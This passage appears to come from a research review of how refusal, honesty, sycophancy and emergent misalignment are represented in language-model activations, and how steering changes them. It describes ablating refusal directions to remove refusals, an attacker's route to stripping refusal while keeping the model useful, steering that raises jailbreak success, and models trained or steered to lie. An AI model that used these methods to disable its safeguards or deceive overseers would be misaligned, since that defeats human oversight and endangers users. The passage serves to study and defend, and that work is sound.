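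Harmfulness directions also varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. Refusal may look one-dimensional because many different judgements about harm lead to the same kind of reply. If so, counting only refusal directions would underestimate how many directions are involved in safety as a whole, because it leaves out those that represent harmfulness.

### Danger or phrasing

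The refusal direction could also reflect grammar. Requests in safety benchmarks are usually commands, such as "Write instructions for" something dangerous. A direction that mainly tracked the phrasing of commands would separate these requests from ordinary prose without representing danger. This is a serious problem for directions computed by contrasting refusals with agreements, because "I can't help with that" and "Here are the steps" differ in grammar as well as meaning.

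Command phrasing is less of a problem for the direction of Arditi and colleagues, because both of their sets consist of instructions. Whatever commands have in common is present in both averages and largely cancels in the subtraction. Zhao and colleagues also used plain instructions in all four of their groups, yet the activations before the reply still clustered by whether the model refused. The causal tests are also hard to explain by phrasing alone. A request for the benefits of yoga is already a command, so making it look more like one is unlikely to produce a refusal.

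Commands are only one possible confound. The harmful and harmless instructions came from different datasets and probably differ in topic, length and vocabulary. Pairs of instructions that differ in a single word would be a better control. The objection about phrasing is partly right, because the direction measures danger poorly. But the bomb example suggests that the direction tracks the decision to refuse more than the grammar of the request.

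### How stock openings shape the direction

One reason for refusal to be concentrated is that refusals tend to start with the same words, as the earlier discussion of curvature explained. Labunets traced this effect from the training data to the refusal direction in OLMo-2-1B, whose developer also released intermediate training checkpoints.

Before chat training, the base model almost never refused, and ablating its difference of averages had almost no effect. After the first stage of chat training, in which the model learns from example replies, it refused nearly all of 60 harmful prompts, and ablation began to reduce refusals. Ablation was more effective after the later stages, although the direction changed little. These stages differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which part of training mattered.

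Labunets next tested whether training on refusals pushes activations along this direction. For each prompt, Labunets took one tiny gradient step on the weights towards the first word of a refusal, recorded the change in activations, and restored the weights. Steps towards refusals moved the activations towards refusal on average, while steps towards harmful answers or random words moved them the other way. At the layer Labunets used for ablation, the main direction of change had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, an angle of about 56 degrees.

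The changes were also concentrated in a few directions, with a stable rank of about 1 to 3 when 60 prompts allowed a maximum of 60. The refusal activations, measured as each harmful prompt's difference from the harmless average, had similar stable ranks.

The stable rank of the first-word targets is one over the share of the most common opening, so it rises from 1 for a single opening to 16 for 16 equally common ones. To see whether variety in the targets carries over to the activations, Labunets first compared nine sets of 80 harmful prompts in the unchanged model. The dataset's own replies began with one to 16 different words, depending on the set. In the sets with more varied openings, the refusal activations had a higher stable rank from the middle layers onwards. Ablation produced fewer harmful answers with these sets, but it reduced refusals almost as much as with the others. The prompts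 also differed between sets, so the openings may not have been the cause.

A training experiment removed that problem by using the same 40 ordinary chemistry questions throughout. Labunets trained separate copies of the model to refuse them, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. With 16 openings, the targets could reach a stable rank of at most 13.3, because 40 examples don't divide evenly among 16 openings. To make the models comparable before ablation, Labunets kept the first saved version from each run that refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the stable rank was again higher, and ablating one direction removed fewer refusals.

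This is good evidence that the wording of refusals in training affects how concentrated refusal becomes, but the models needed different numbers of training steps to reach 60%. Ablation was most effective within a narrow window of training, so this timing could explain part of the difference.

Varied openings remain largely untested as a defence. Labunets ablated only one direction at a time. If sixteen openings spread refusal over four directions, an attacker who removed all four might do as well as before, provided the model still worked properly. Labunets expects variety alone to fall short of a complete defence, and it would at most complement tamper-resistant training. Labunets also tested the direction on the same prompts used to find it, which favours the attacker and leaves open how well removing it would work on new prompts. The theory covers only the first word of a reply and training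 on example replies, while most chat models also go through later training stages with other objectives.

These results all come from one small model family, and even a second training run on the same data might behave differently. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 models with a billion parameters each. When two models shared a pretraining run (the long first stage of training on general text) and differed only in the order of the later training examples, their non-refusal rates on individual jailbreaks correlated at 0.98. When they came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.81. The comparison didn't measure the geometry of refusal, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment above on more than one pretraining run.

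### Why a large effect does not show sensitivity

Adding and ablating directions mainly tests concentration, the claim that refusal depends on few directions, but it also provides some evidence on separability. In seven models, Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating the difference of averages lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by 3 to 8 points. When they instead ablated directions found by gradient descent, the drop was about 40% smaller on average. Part of the side effect therefore came from how the direction was computed, and refusal is more separable than the first experiments suggested.

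Ablating a direction can remove most refusals even if the model is barely sensitive to small moves along it, because ablation is a large move. Suppose a model's refusal logit is 3, so it refuses 95.3% of the time, and each unit the activations move against the refusal direction lowers the logit by 0.5. Ablation moves them 10 units, which lowers the logit to −2 and the refusal rate to 12%. A move of 0.1 units would lower the refusal rate only to 95.0%, a divergence of about 0.00006 nats.

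The length of a push also means little by itself, because activations differ in size between models and grow from layer to layer. Joad and colleagues used strengths of 100 for Gemma, 15 for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama, but these numbers don't show that Llama is forty times as sensitive as Gemma. To correct for size, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) divides each refusal direction by the average length of the activations at its layer. Researchers could then measure how quickly the probability of refusal changes for small pushes, such as 1% or 2% of the typical length, and compare the result with pushes in random directions. Existing comparisons show that refusal directions have more influence than random ones when the intervention is large.

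A steep response to those small pushes would identify a high-sensitivity activation direction, but not a stiff direction in the weights. As the first section showed, one activation direction corresponds to many weight directions, and an experiment must change the weights to show which of them are stiff.

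## Honesty, deference and broad misalignment in the activations

Refusals are easy to recognise in a model's replies, but a lie can look exactly like an honest mistake. Researchers who study honesty therefore usually start with the model's activations. They look for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, then test whether shifting the activations along it changes the output.

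### Finding a truth direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran Llama-2 models on short statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and recorded the activations around the closing full stop. They chose this position because copying its activations from a true statement into a false one shifted the model's output towards "TRUE".

One way to get a direction is the difference of means between true and false statements, as for refusal. Another is logistic regression, which looks for the θ and b that bring

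p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ·h + b)))

as close as possible to 1 on true statements and to 0 on false ones, where h is the activation. The fitted θ is the direction. A classifier of this kind is a linear probe, because it depends only on a weighted sum of the activations.

The two methods can give different directions. Logistic regression is fitted only to separate the examples, so it tilts θ away from other features that overlap with truth. This can improve classification while moving θ off the direction that affects the output. Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding each direction to the model's activations on false statements and measuring how far the output shifted towards "true". A score of 0 means no shift, and 1 means that the output favoured "true" as strongly as it did for true statements. They computed the directions from statements about cities and tested them on Spanish translations. In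 the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although both classified the translations about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55.

A direction can change the model's verdict without representing truth. Marks and Tegmark also computed a direction by contrasting likely and unlikely final words in text that was neither true nor false. It detected truth poorly, yet it scored 0.70 in the same test of the 13-billion-parameter model. True translations are more probable as text (a correlation of 0.95), which may explain why this direction worked.

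Early truth probes had trouble with statements containing "not" because the direction separating true from false negated statements was roughly perpendicular to the one for ordinary statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explain this in *Truth is Universal* with a two-dimensional subspace. One direction, g, tracks truth in general, and another, p, changes sign when the statement is negated. If g and p are perpendicular and equally long, ordinary statements separate along g + p and negated ones along g − p. These two directions are perpendicular, so a probe trained only on ordinary statements does no better than guessing on negated ones. Training on both kinds allows g to be isolated. Their detector classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. In realistic scenarios where the model produced the lies, it reached 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

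### Transfer to other topics

Agreement between tasks was weaker in later tests. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven question-answering datasets to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The probes transferred between general-knowledge datasets, but mostly failed to transfer between general knowledge and biology or mathematics. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5.

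It is too strong to call such pairs nearly orthogonal, as Azizian and colleagues do. In the 3,584-dimensional activations they studied, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 would still be a considerable overlap. Their labels also concern accuracy, so these probes measure something closer to confidence than to honesty.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used statements that were true or false by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as a matter of ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others. It failed almost completely on sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its own earlier answer for the one the user preferred, with an AUROC of about 0.55. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above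 a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing, and a lower value means the probe tends to rank examples the wrong way round.

A probe trained on every kind of data at once did well on all of them, including sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist but that training on one kind of example does not find them. However, this joint probe had been trained on every kind of lie it was tested on. Azizian and colleagues found that a joint probe's performance dropped sharply when they left the target task out of the training mixture. With the task included, the joint probe came close to the specialised ones, and adding up the separate probes worked about as well. A "general" direction may therefore be a sum of specialised ones, and there would then be no particular reason to expect it to work on a new kind of lie.

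Ying and colleagues counted the directions by training a probe on all the data, removing its direction from the activations, and training another on what remained. Probes along the first five perpendicular directions were all accurate across the different kinds of truth. After removing these directions and others that only some kinds shared, they could still find four directions for each kind that worked for that kind and hardly at all for the others. Probes can therefore read truth along many directions, but the model may not need them all, since the same information can appear in several places without affecting the output.

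### Detecting deliberate deception

Marks and Tegmark explicitly excluded deception from their definition of truth. To detect deception, researchers often train a probe on identical text that follows different instructions. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, and the reply in both cases is the start of the same true statement. The probe is trained to classify which instruction came before the reply.

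In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested such probes on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B. The standard instruction gave an average AUROC of 0.69, and the best single alternative gave 0.72. Choosing the best instruction separately for each dataset gave 0.80, but they made that choice after seeing the results, which inflates the figure. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the layer explained less than 3%.

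By contrast, probes trained on examples from the target dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. This suggests that deception is easy to detect once a probe has been trained on the right sort of example, but the near-perfect scores could also come from quirks of each dataset. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer between lies about geography, science and history in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but cautions that the lies shared a template, which the probe may have detected instead.

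### Representing the truth and telling it

The standard probe in Natarajan and colleagues' study scored 0.374 on MASK benchmark questions where Gemma knew the facts. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples can produce a score below 0.5 even when the model still represents the truth, so a low score alone doesn't show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

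Jayabahu used a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it correctly to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Training with rewards produced a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to the rival in every test. Jayabahu then trained a probe on conversations with allies to read the secret bit. The probe scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals.

This happens because the true bit and the expected answer are always equal with an ally, so the training examples cannot show which one the probe reads. With a rival they are always opposite, so a probe that reads the expected answer ranks the true bits almost perfectly backwards, and its two scores must add up to one (0.006 for the truth and 0.994 for the expected answer). A probe that Jayabahu trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit perfectly.

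The model's activations therefore still contained the truth while it lied. The truth is easier to retain here than in ordinary conversation, because the prompt states the bit and the activations may just hold a copy of it. Jayabahu also doesn't show that the same ambiguity explains earlier low scores such as the 0.374. But the result distinguishes two things that "honesty direction" can mean. One direction can represent what is true while another influences whether the model says it, and only the second would control honesty.

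### Pushing a model towards honesty or deception

Steering along truth directions has had small effects. Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along the directions they found and measured its log-odds of giving the correct answer over a wrong one of the same type. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-odds by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered them by 0.07. If a model gives the correct answer a 90% probability in a two-way choice, a rise of 0.05 takes that to 90.4%, a divergence of about 0.0001 nats. They used only one steering strength, so the result doesn't show what stronger steering would do.

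Steering along directions for deception itself can have much larger effects. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told because a prompt ordered it to (instructed) with lies it told because the scenario gave it an incentive (spontaneous). A judge model rated fabrication from 0 to 100. On prompts with an incentive but no order to lie, the average rating was 6 without steering, 46 with the direction from spontaneous lies and 85 with the direction from instructed lies. Steering the opposite way made 86% of fabricated replies honest with the spontaneous direction and 97% with the instructed one.

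Random directions of the same strength turned 35% of the fabricated replies honest, so part of the effect comes simply from disturbing the model. The sample was also small. Still, the wide gap suggests that spontaneous and instructed fabrication share some mechanisms.

The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception was barely better than guessing (53% accuracy). At that token, the directions for spontaneous and instructed fabrication were almost perpendicular (a cosine of 0.05), though both could induce fabrication. Similarly, distinct directions for refusal pushed the model to the same outcome. Luikham reports the 0.05 cosine for layer 35 but steered at layers 19 to 32, so the directions may overlap more at the steered layers.

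Pushing a model's activations along a direction can also change its judgement with little effect on its conduct. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, scaled each direction so that one unit (a class gap) moved the average activation without the behaviour to the average with it. In Llama-3.1-8B, two class gaps along the deception direction made the model somewhat more likely to call a role-playing transcript deceptive (0.35 on the scale Marks and Tegmark used). Ratings of deception in the model's own replies moved by at most 1.3 points on a 10-point scale at any strength. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) also reports that steering sparse autoencoder features labelled as deception failed to prevent strategic lying, so finding a feature associated with deception is not enough to control it.

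### Agreement and praise

Researchers studying deference have often used a single direction for sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) split sycophancy into agreement with false claims and exaggerated praise, and compared both with agreement when the user is right. They restricted the main tests to facts the model could recall. For each behaviour, they computed differences of means on nine datasets and took the main direction the differences shared.

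In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical (a cosine of 0.99). By layer 25, the cosine had fallen to 0.07, although it rose somewhat after layer 30. The cosine between the praise direction and either agreement direction stayed below 0.2 throughout.

Steering could change the behaviours separately. The table gives the average change over all layers, in percentage points:

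| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
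| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The unsteered model answered these questions correctly, so every added case of sycophantic agreement is a wrong answer. In Qwen3-30B, that steering therefore lowered accuracy by about 17 points on average. Steering against genuine agreement made the model stop agreeing with users who were right. A defender who suppressed agreement in general would risk the same effect.

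Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise have distinct representations. The evidence is strong for praise, but a simpler account fits the two kinds of agreement equally well. Suppose the activations contain one direction a for agreeing with the user and a perpendicular direction t, equally strong, for giving a correct answer. Sycophantic agreement is then at a − t, genuine agreement at a + t, correct disagreement at −a + t and incorrect disagreement at −a − t. If all four kinds of reply are equally common, subtracting the mean of all other replies from the mean for sycophantic agreement gives the direction a − t, and doing the same for genuine agreement gives a + t. These directions are perpendicular, even though the model has only one representation of agreement. In early layers that do not yet represent correctness, t is zero and the two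 directions coincide, as they did in Qwen.

The selective steering also fits this account. Steering along a − t favours replies that wrongly agree with the user, which are possible only when the user's claim is false. The experiments therefore rule out a single direction for all agreement, but two underlying features may be enough to produce the separation.

This would make sycophancy partly about honesty, but t cannot just be the general truth direction, because ordinary truth probes failed on sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues found that these probes worked better before chat training. In Llama-70B, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. Chat training apparently moved the model's representation of sycophantic lies away from that of other falsehoods.

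Results from less artificial conversations were weaker. In SYCON-Bench, where a user presses a false belief over several turns, steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement made it give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for genuine agreement. But steering in either direction increased the number of times the model changed its position by a similar amount (0.14 for sycophantic agreement and 0.10 for genuine agreement).

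Agreement and praise are also separate in people's ratings. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) finds three factors, uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, which still share an overall construct. That may help explain why researchers have been able to steer "sycophancy" with a single direction. A direction averaged over mixed examples overlaps with each component, so a large enough push along it can affect all of them.

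Few studies have examined the effect of authority figures separately. Bajwa and Poesio came closest with a sycophancy test in which every user claimed to be a professor of the relevant subject. They steered with directions computed from these conversations, so their results mix any effect of expertise with the effect of the user's belief. Repeating the test with users who make the same claims but don't say they are professors would separate the two effects.

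### Personas and broad misalignment

Researchers can also treat sycophancy as a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to compute a persona vector for a trait. An automated procedure uses a plain-language description of the trait to produce two contrasting sets of replies, and the vector is the difference between the average activations on each set. Developers can then monitor the trait by measuring activations along the vector, or suppress it by subtracting the vector. The method gives one direction for any trait someone can describe, so finding one is not evidence that the trait depends on a single direction.

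Researchers studying emergent misalignment have found persona-like directions without choosing the trait in advance. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, to behave maliciously on unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health or car maintenance. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations on 44 test prompts before and after this training.

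Wang and colleagues ranked the features by how much their activity rose, steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious replies, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions suppressed them. The researchers limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of replies were incoherent. The feature was active in every misaligned version they examined, whatever the subject of the bad advice.

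Wang and colleagues kept ten features for closer study, but this does not mean that the behaviour needs ten directions. They cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues (2025) as evidence that a low-dimensional subspace of the activations can describe such broad changes.

Misalignment also involves a loss of normal behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the features whose activity fell most after the same kind of training. The feature with the largest fall is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of replies incoherent. Yet many of the features that restored good behaviour caused little bad behaviour when subtracted from the original model. The toxic persona feature could both cause misalignment when added and reduce it when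 subtracted. Adding one direction may therefore be enough to cause misalignment even if the trained model's behaviour depends on several.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four open-weight models as in GPT-4o. Training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception, and weakened those for the assistant's identity. Steering single features raised the misalignment rate to as much as 62% in aligned models and brought it close to its original level in misaligned ones.

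A stricter test is to remove these directions during fine-tuning and see whether misalignment still develops. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a low-rank subspace, computed before any fine-tuning, that four unrelated kinds of bad data share. The overlap was 657 times that of random subspaces, and 82% of the shared part lay outside a subspace for writing style. Removing the low-rank subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same rank made no difference. This is good evidence that misalignment is concentrated in a few directions, although it comes from a single model in which misalignment was weak.

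How far misalignment spreads also depends on the training task. In the synthetic tests of *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment trained in one domain spread more to others when the aligned model had learned the task well. This may be because well-learned tasks use computations that several domains share. A common direction found with one set of tasks may therefore matter less for another.

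### Is refusal unusually concentrated?

Refusals tend to begin with a few stock phrases, which makes refusal more concentrated, as described in the previous section. Honest replies have no stock opening. If these phrases were the main cause of refusal's concentration, honesty and misalignment should both be more spread out than refusal.

Honesty fits this prediction. Probes for one kind of lie often miss another, and removing several general truth directions still leaves specialised ones. But these results concern detecting a behaviour in the activations, while the main evidence on refusal comes from removing one direction and measuring what the model then does. Refusal might also look scattered if researchers trained a separate probe for each kind of request. The directions for 11 kinds of refusal differed, but pushing along any of them had much the same effect.

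A few directions can control a behaviour even when it has no fixed verbal form, as in emergent misalignment. Malicious replies range from advice to rob a bank to talk of controlling humans, yet one feature can induce or suppress them, and removing one small subspace during training prevents them. The choice of persona could be an early decision that affects much of the text, as the choice to refuse is elsewhere.

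Praise, like refusal, often uses stock phrases ("You are brilliant"). In Llama-3.1-8B, steering changed praise over five times as much as sycophantic agreement, but in both Qwen models it changed praise less. Stock phrasing therefore does not reliably make a behaviour easier to steer, at least with this method.

The evidence that refusal is unusually concentrated is therefore weak. The wording of refusals probably makes them more concentrated, but no study here compares all these behaviours in the same model with the same number of examples. Such a comparison would need to vary the wording within each behaviour and then remove one, two, four or more directions until the behaviour stopped.

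### Reading, pushing and sensitivity

Azizian, Natarajan and Jayabahu tested only whether a probe could read truth or deception from the activations, which doesn't show how sensitive the model is to changes in them. Marks and Tegmark, Luikham, Vennemeyer, and Wang also changed the activations and measured the result. Their experiments show that changing activations along a direction can affect a verdict or a reply, but mostly with large pushes. OpenAI's test of the assistant feature, for example, used a push 40% as long as a typical activation.

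Bajwa and Poesio came closer to measuring sensitivity, because they tried several strengths in comparable units. On arithmetic questions, moving the activations half a class gap along the difference-of-means direction for sycophancy barely changed the judge's ratings. Moving them a full class gap raised the ratings from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10, but coherence was only 4.2, compared with 9.2 at half a gap. At two class gaps, the replies were completely incoherent. The jump in ratings may partly reflect how the judge rated broken text. If the jump is real, sycophancy is insensitive to moderate pushes and changes abruptly beyond half a class gap, so curvature measured at the starting point would not predict the change.

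Only the study of the persona subspace looked at a small change to the weights. It reports that the link to broad misalignment was measurable after the first training step and predicted later changes over as many as 375 steps. Its main measure was a difference in log-probabilities, which can shift without changing the reply. This is evidence that misalignment responds to small weight changes, but it doesn't show that the direction is stiff, because the study didn't compare it with equally large weight changes in other directions. The studies of honesty and deference didn't include a first-step measurement.

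## What steering changes in the output, and at what cost

Most of the steering experiments described so far pushed a model's activations hard along one direction and checked whether a chosen behaviour changed. Few measured how much the rest of the output changed. For small pushes, the Fisher matrix can predict the total change in the output probabilities. It also gives the push that achieves a chosen effect with the least total change.

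### From a push to a change in the output

Suppose steering adds a small vector δ to the activations at some layer. The remaining layers carry this push forward to the final activations, where it becomes approximately Jδ. J is the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how fast each final activation changes with each activation at the steered layer. The model then turns the final activations into probabilities, using a stored vector w for each token in its vocabulary. H is the Fisher matrix for this last step, and it equals the covariance of the token vectors, with each token weighted by its current probability. Combining the two steps gives

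G = JᵀHJ and KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ

where the divergence is between the next-token probabilities before and after the push.

If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, then H = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₂)(w₁ − w₂)ᵀ. A push then matters only as far as it favours one token over the other, and it matters most when the two are equally likely. When the model is almost certain of the next token, H is close to zero.

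In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) tested the formula on 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, pushing the activations at three depths. Across 99 measurements, the median ratio of measured to predicted change was 1.000, with a range of 0.948 to 1.224. Picozzi fitted no constants, so the agreement is strong evidence that the formula works for small pushes.

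The eigenvectors of G with large eigenvalues are the high-sensitivity activation directions. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted them with the effective rank, a soft count that is higher when the eigenvalues are closer to equal. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 activation dimensions, the median was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was between 3 and 6 out of 4,096, but they estimated only the top 50 directions in those two models.

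These low counts partly reflect the choice of prompts. Wang and colleagues used only texts where the three likeliest next tokens were verb forms with a combined probability of at least 70%. With only three possible tokens, H has a rank of at most two, so such texts allow few sensitive directions in any model. Picozzi found no sharp cutoff in the spectrum of H. From the second eigenvalue to about the 80th, the eigenvalues fell roughly in inverse proportion to their position, so a threshold ten times lower includes about ten times as many directions.

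### Why the length of a push is arbitrary

The ordinary length of a push δ depends on the units of the activations. If we make one layer's activations ten times larger along some direction and adjust the next weights to compensate, the model gives exactly the same output for every text, but distances along that direction are ten times longer. The next weights can compensate for any invertible linear change of the activations in the same way. None of these changes affects δᵀGδ, because G changes in a way that cancels the change in δ.

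Chentsov's theorem also supports using the Fisher metric to measure distances between outputs. Splitting an outcome into several versions in fixed proportions, such as two spellings of the same word, adds no information, so it should not change the distance between two distributions. The theorem shows that the Fisher metric is the only one, up to an overall scale, that meets this requirement. Output distances also agree better across models than distances between middle-layer activations. When Picozzi ranked pairs of texts by their distance in ten different models, the average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for outputs and 0.62 for activations.

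Some arbitrary choices remain even with the metric. The eigenvalues of G still depend on the units, as they do for weights, so a count of high-sensitivity directions depends on the coordinates the network uses. G is also nearly singular, so in practice researchers add a small matrix to it before inverting it. If they choose this matrix again after changing coordinates, they get a different push. In Pythia-410M, the difference was typically larger than the original push.

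### The push that changes the output least

Let q be the gradient of the quantity to change, such as the log-odds of refusing, with respect to the activations. A small push δ changes this quantity by about q·δ. The aim is to find the δ that minimises ½ δᵀGδ subject to q·δ = g, where g is the desired gain.

At the minimum, Gδ must be parallel to q. Otherwise, a small shift of δ perpendicular to q would lower the cost and leave the gain unchanged. So δ is a multiple of G⁻¹q, and the required gain fixes the multiple:

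δ = g G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q), at a cost of g² / (2qᵀG⁻¹q)

The plain alternative is to push along q itself, with δ = gq/(qᵀq).

Take a model with two activation dimensions and G = diag(100, 1), and let the target gradient be (1, 1). The plain push is (0.5g, 0.5g), which costs ½(100 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25)g², or about 12.6g². The corrected push is about (0.01g, 0.99g), and it costs about 0.5g². Both achieve the same gain, but the corrected push gets nearly all of it from the direction to which the output is less sensitive. Other target gradients give different savings:

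| Target gradient | Cost of plain push | Cost of corrected push |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 12.6g² | 0.5g² |
| (1, 0) | 50g² | 50g² |
| (0, 1) | 0.5g² | 0.5g² |

Picozzi proves that the saving is at most (M + m)²/(4Mm), where M and m are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. When M = 100 and m = 1, this bound is about 25.5, which the first row reaches. There is no saving when the target gradient lies along a single eigenvector, as in the other two rows.

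Steering that changes the output only a little therefore uses directions of lower sensitivity where possible. If a behaviour depended only on high-sensitivity directions, as in the second row, any small push that changed the behaviour would also change the output a lot.

Some of that change is intended. If a model refuses with probability p, shifting the log-odds of refusal by g requires a change in the output of at least ½p(1 − p)g², which is never more than 0.125g². A change of 50g² would be at least 400 times what the shift in refusal requires, and the rest would be side effects, some of which may only be rewording. A highly sensitive direction is therefore not necessarily good for targeted steering. An attacker who wants to remove refusal and keep the model useful would do better with directions that affect the odds of refusal and little else.

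### Testing the corrected push

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) developed this correction for the final layer in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. They point out that a probe is a rule for measuring activations, not a displacement, so adding it to the activations is a type mismatch. In one test, they steered Gemma-3-4B from "maintain" towards "maintains" after a phrase ending in "to build and". Midway through, uncorrected steering had moved a good deal of probability to the unrelated token "to", while corrected steering moved it directly from the base verbs to their third-person forms.

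Park and colleagues prove that the push that causes the least total change also causes the least unwanted change if the output meets two conditions. The tokens that express the target concept must come in pairs that differ only in that concept, such as "father" and "mother", and the odds within every pair must be the same. Verb forms roughly meet these conditions, but refusal meets them poorly because a refusal and a helpful answer to the same request do not match word for word. For refusal, the push that causes the least total change may therefore not cause the least unwanted change.

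Steering usually takes place well before the final layer, where J matters too. Wang and colleagues tested the full correction on three kinds of verb inflection. They steered each text until the target form reached a set probability, then measured the unwanted change among unrelated tokens. At the median, five existing methods caused 1.4 to 6.5 times as much unwanted change as the full correction in GPT-2 Small, and 1.8 to 3.6 times as much at the early and middle layers of the two larger models, Llama and Qwen. Replacing only G with the identity matrix raised unwanted change by a factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama and 2.5 in Qwen. Using H without J also raised it in GPT-2 Small and Qwen, by factors of 1.4 to 3.6.

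The advantage over the identity matrix was no longer significant at the deepest layers tested in the larger models. The comparisons also exclude cases where either method failed to reach the target, which happened often with some methods.

Picozzi tested whether the formula predicts the saving. Across 3,515 comparisons in 11 models, the measured saving was typically 97% of the predicted one. On average, plain pushes changed the output about 12 times as much as corrected ones when applied a quarter of the way through the network, and about 7 times as much when applied three-quarters of the way through.

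Picozzi also tested the method on two behaviours more relevant to safety, using two Qwen chat models with under two billion parameters. At the same average effect, the corrected push caused 8 to 74 times less unwanted change than the plain one when steering against sycophancy, and 30 to 190 times less when steering towards true statements about capital cities. A 20-question multiple-choice test found no difference between the two methods. The test may have been too coarse to detect one, since each question is worth five percentage points, but the unwanted change may also include many differences that users would never notice.

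Those pushes were specific to each prompt. To make a reusable one, Picozzi computed a single push from four prompts and averaged G over four other reference prompts, whose output was meant to stay the same. In all 24 settings, the push moved eight new prompts in the intended direction on average. It changed the continuations of the reference prompts about a third to a sixth as much as a plain push did. A developer could use harmful requests as the reference prompts, to protect refusal while steering something else. Picozzi did not test this, and neither Picozzi nor Wang and colleagues measured refusal.

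### Steering for other purposes can weaken refusal

Steering vectors built for harmless purposes often weaken refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) describes tests on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering towards self-awareness raised the attack success rate from 4% to 42%, and adding simple jailbreaks raised it to 80%. Vectors that overlapped more with the refusal direction tended to weaken refusal more, and removing the overlap reduced this effect.

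Steering for a purpose unrelated to safety can still weaken refusal. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports this effect in Llama and Gemma models from vectors for following instructions or producing JSON, a data format. The vectors made refusal phrases less likely in the first few tokens of the reply. Attacks that adapt to the model then succeeded up to 99% of the time.

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) measured how much of this damage is avoidable. They steered three models towards corrigibility (accepting correction from developers), power-seeking and self-awareness, using vectors computed from contrasting prompts. They tested the models on harmful requests from JailbreakBench in seven scenarios: one with no attack, three with fixed jailbreak templates and three with attacks that adapt to the model.

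They compared the original vectors with two repaired versions. One simply removed the component along the refusal direction. The other, called CAST, searched for a different direction r̂ to remove:

v* = v − r̂(r̂·v)

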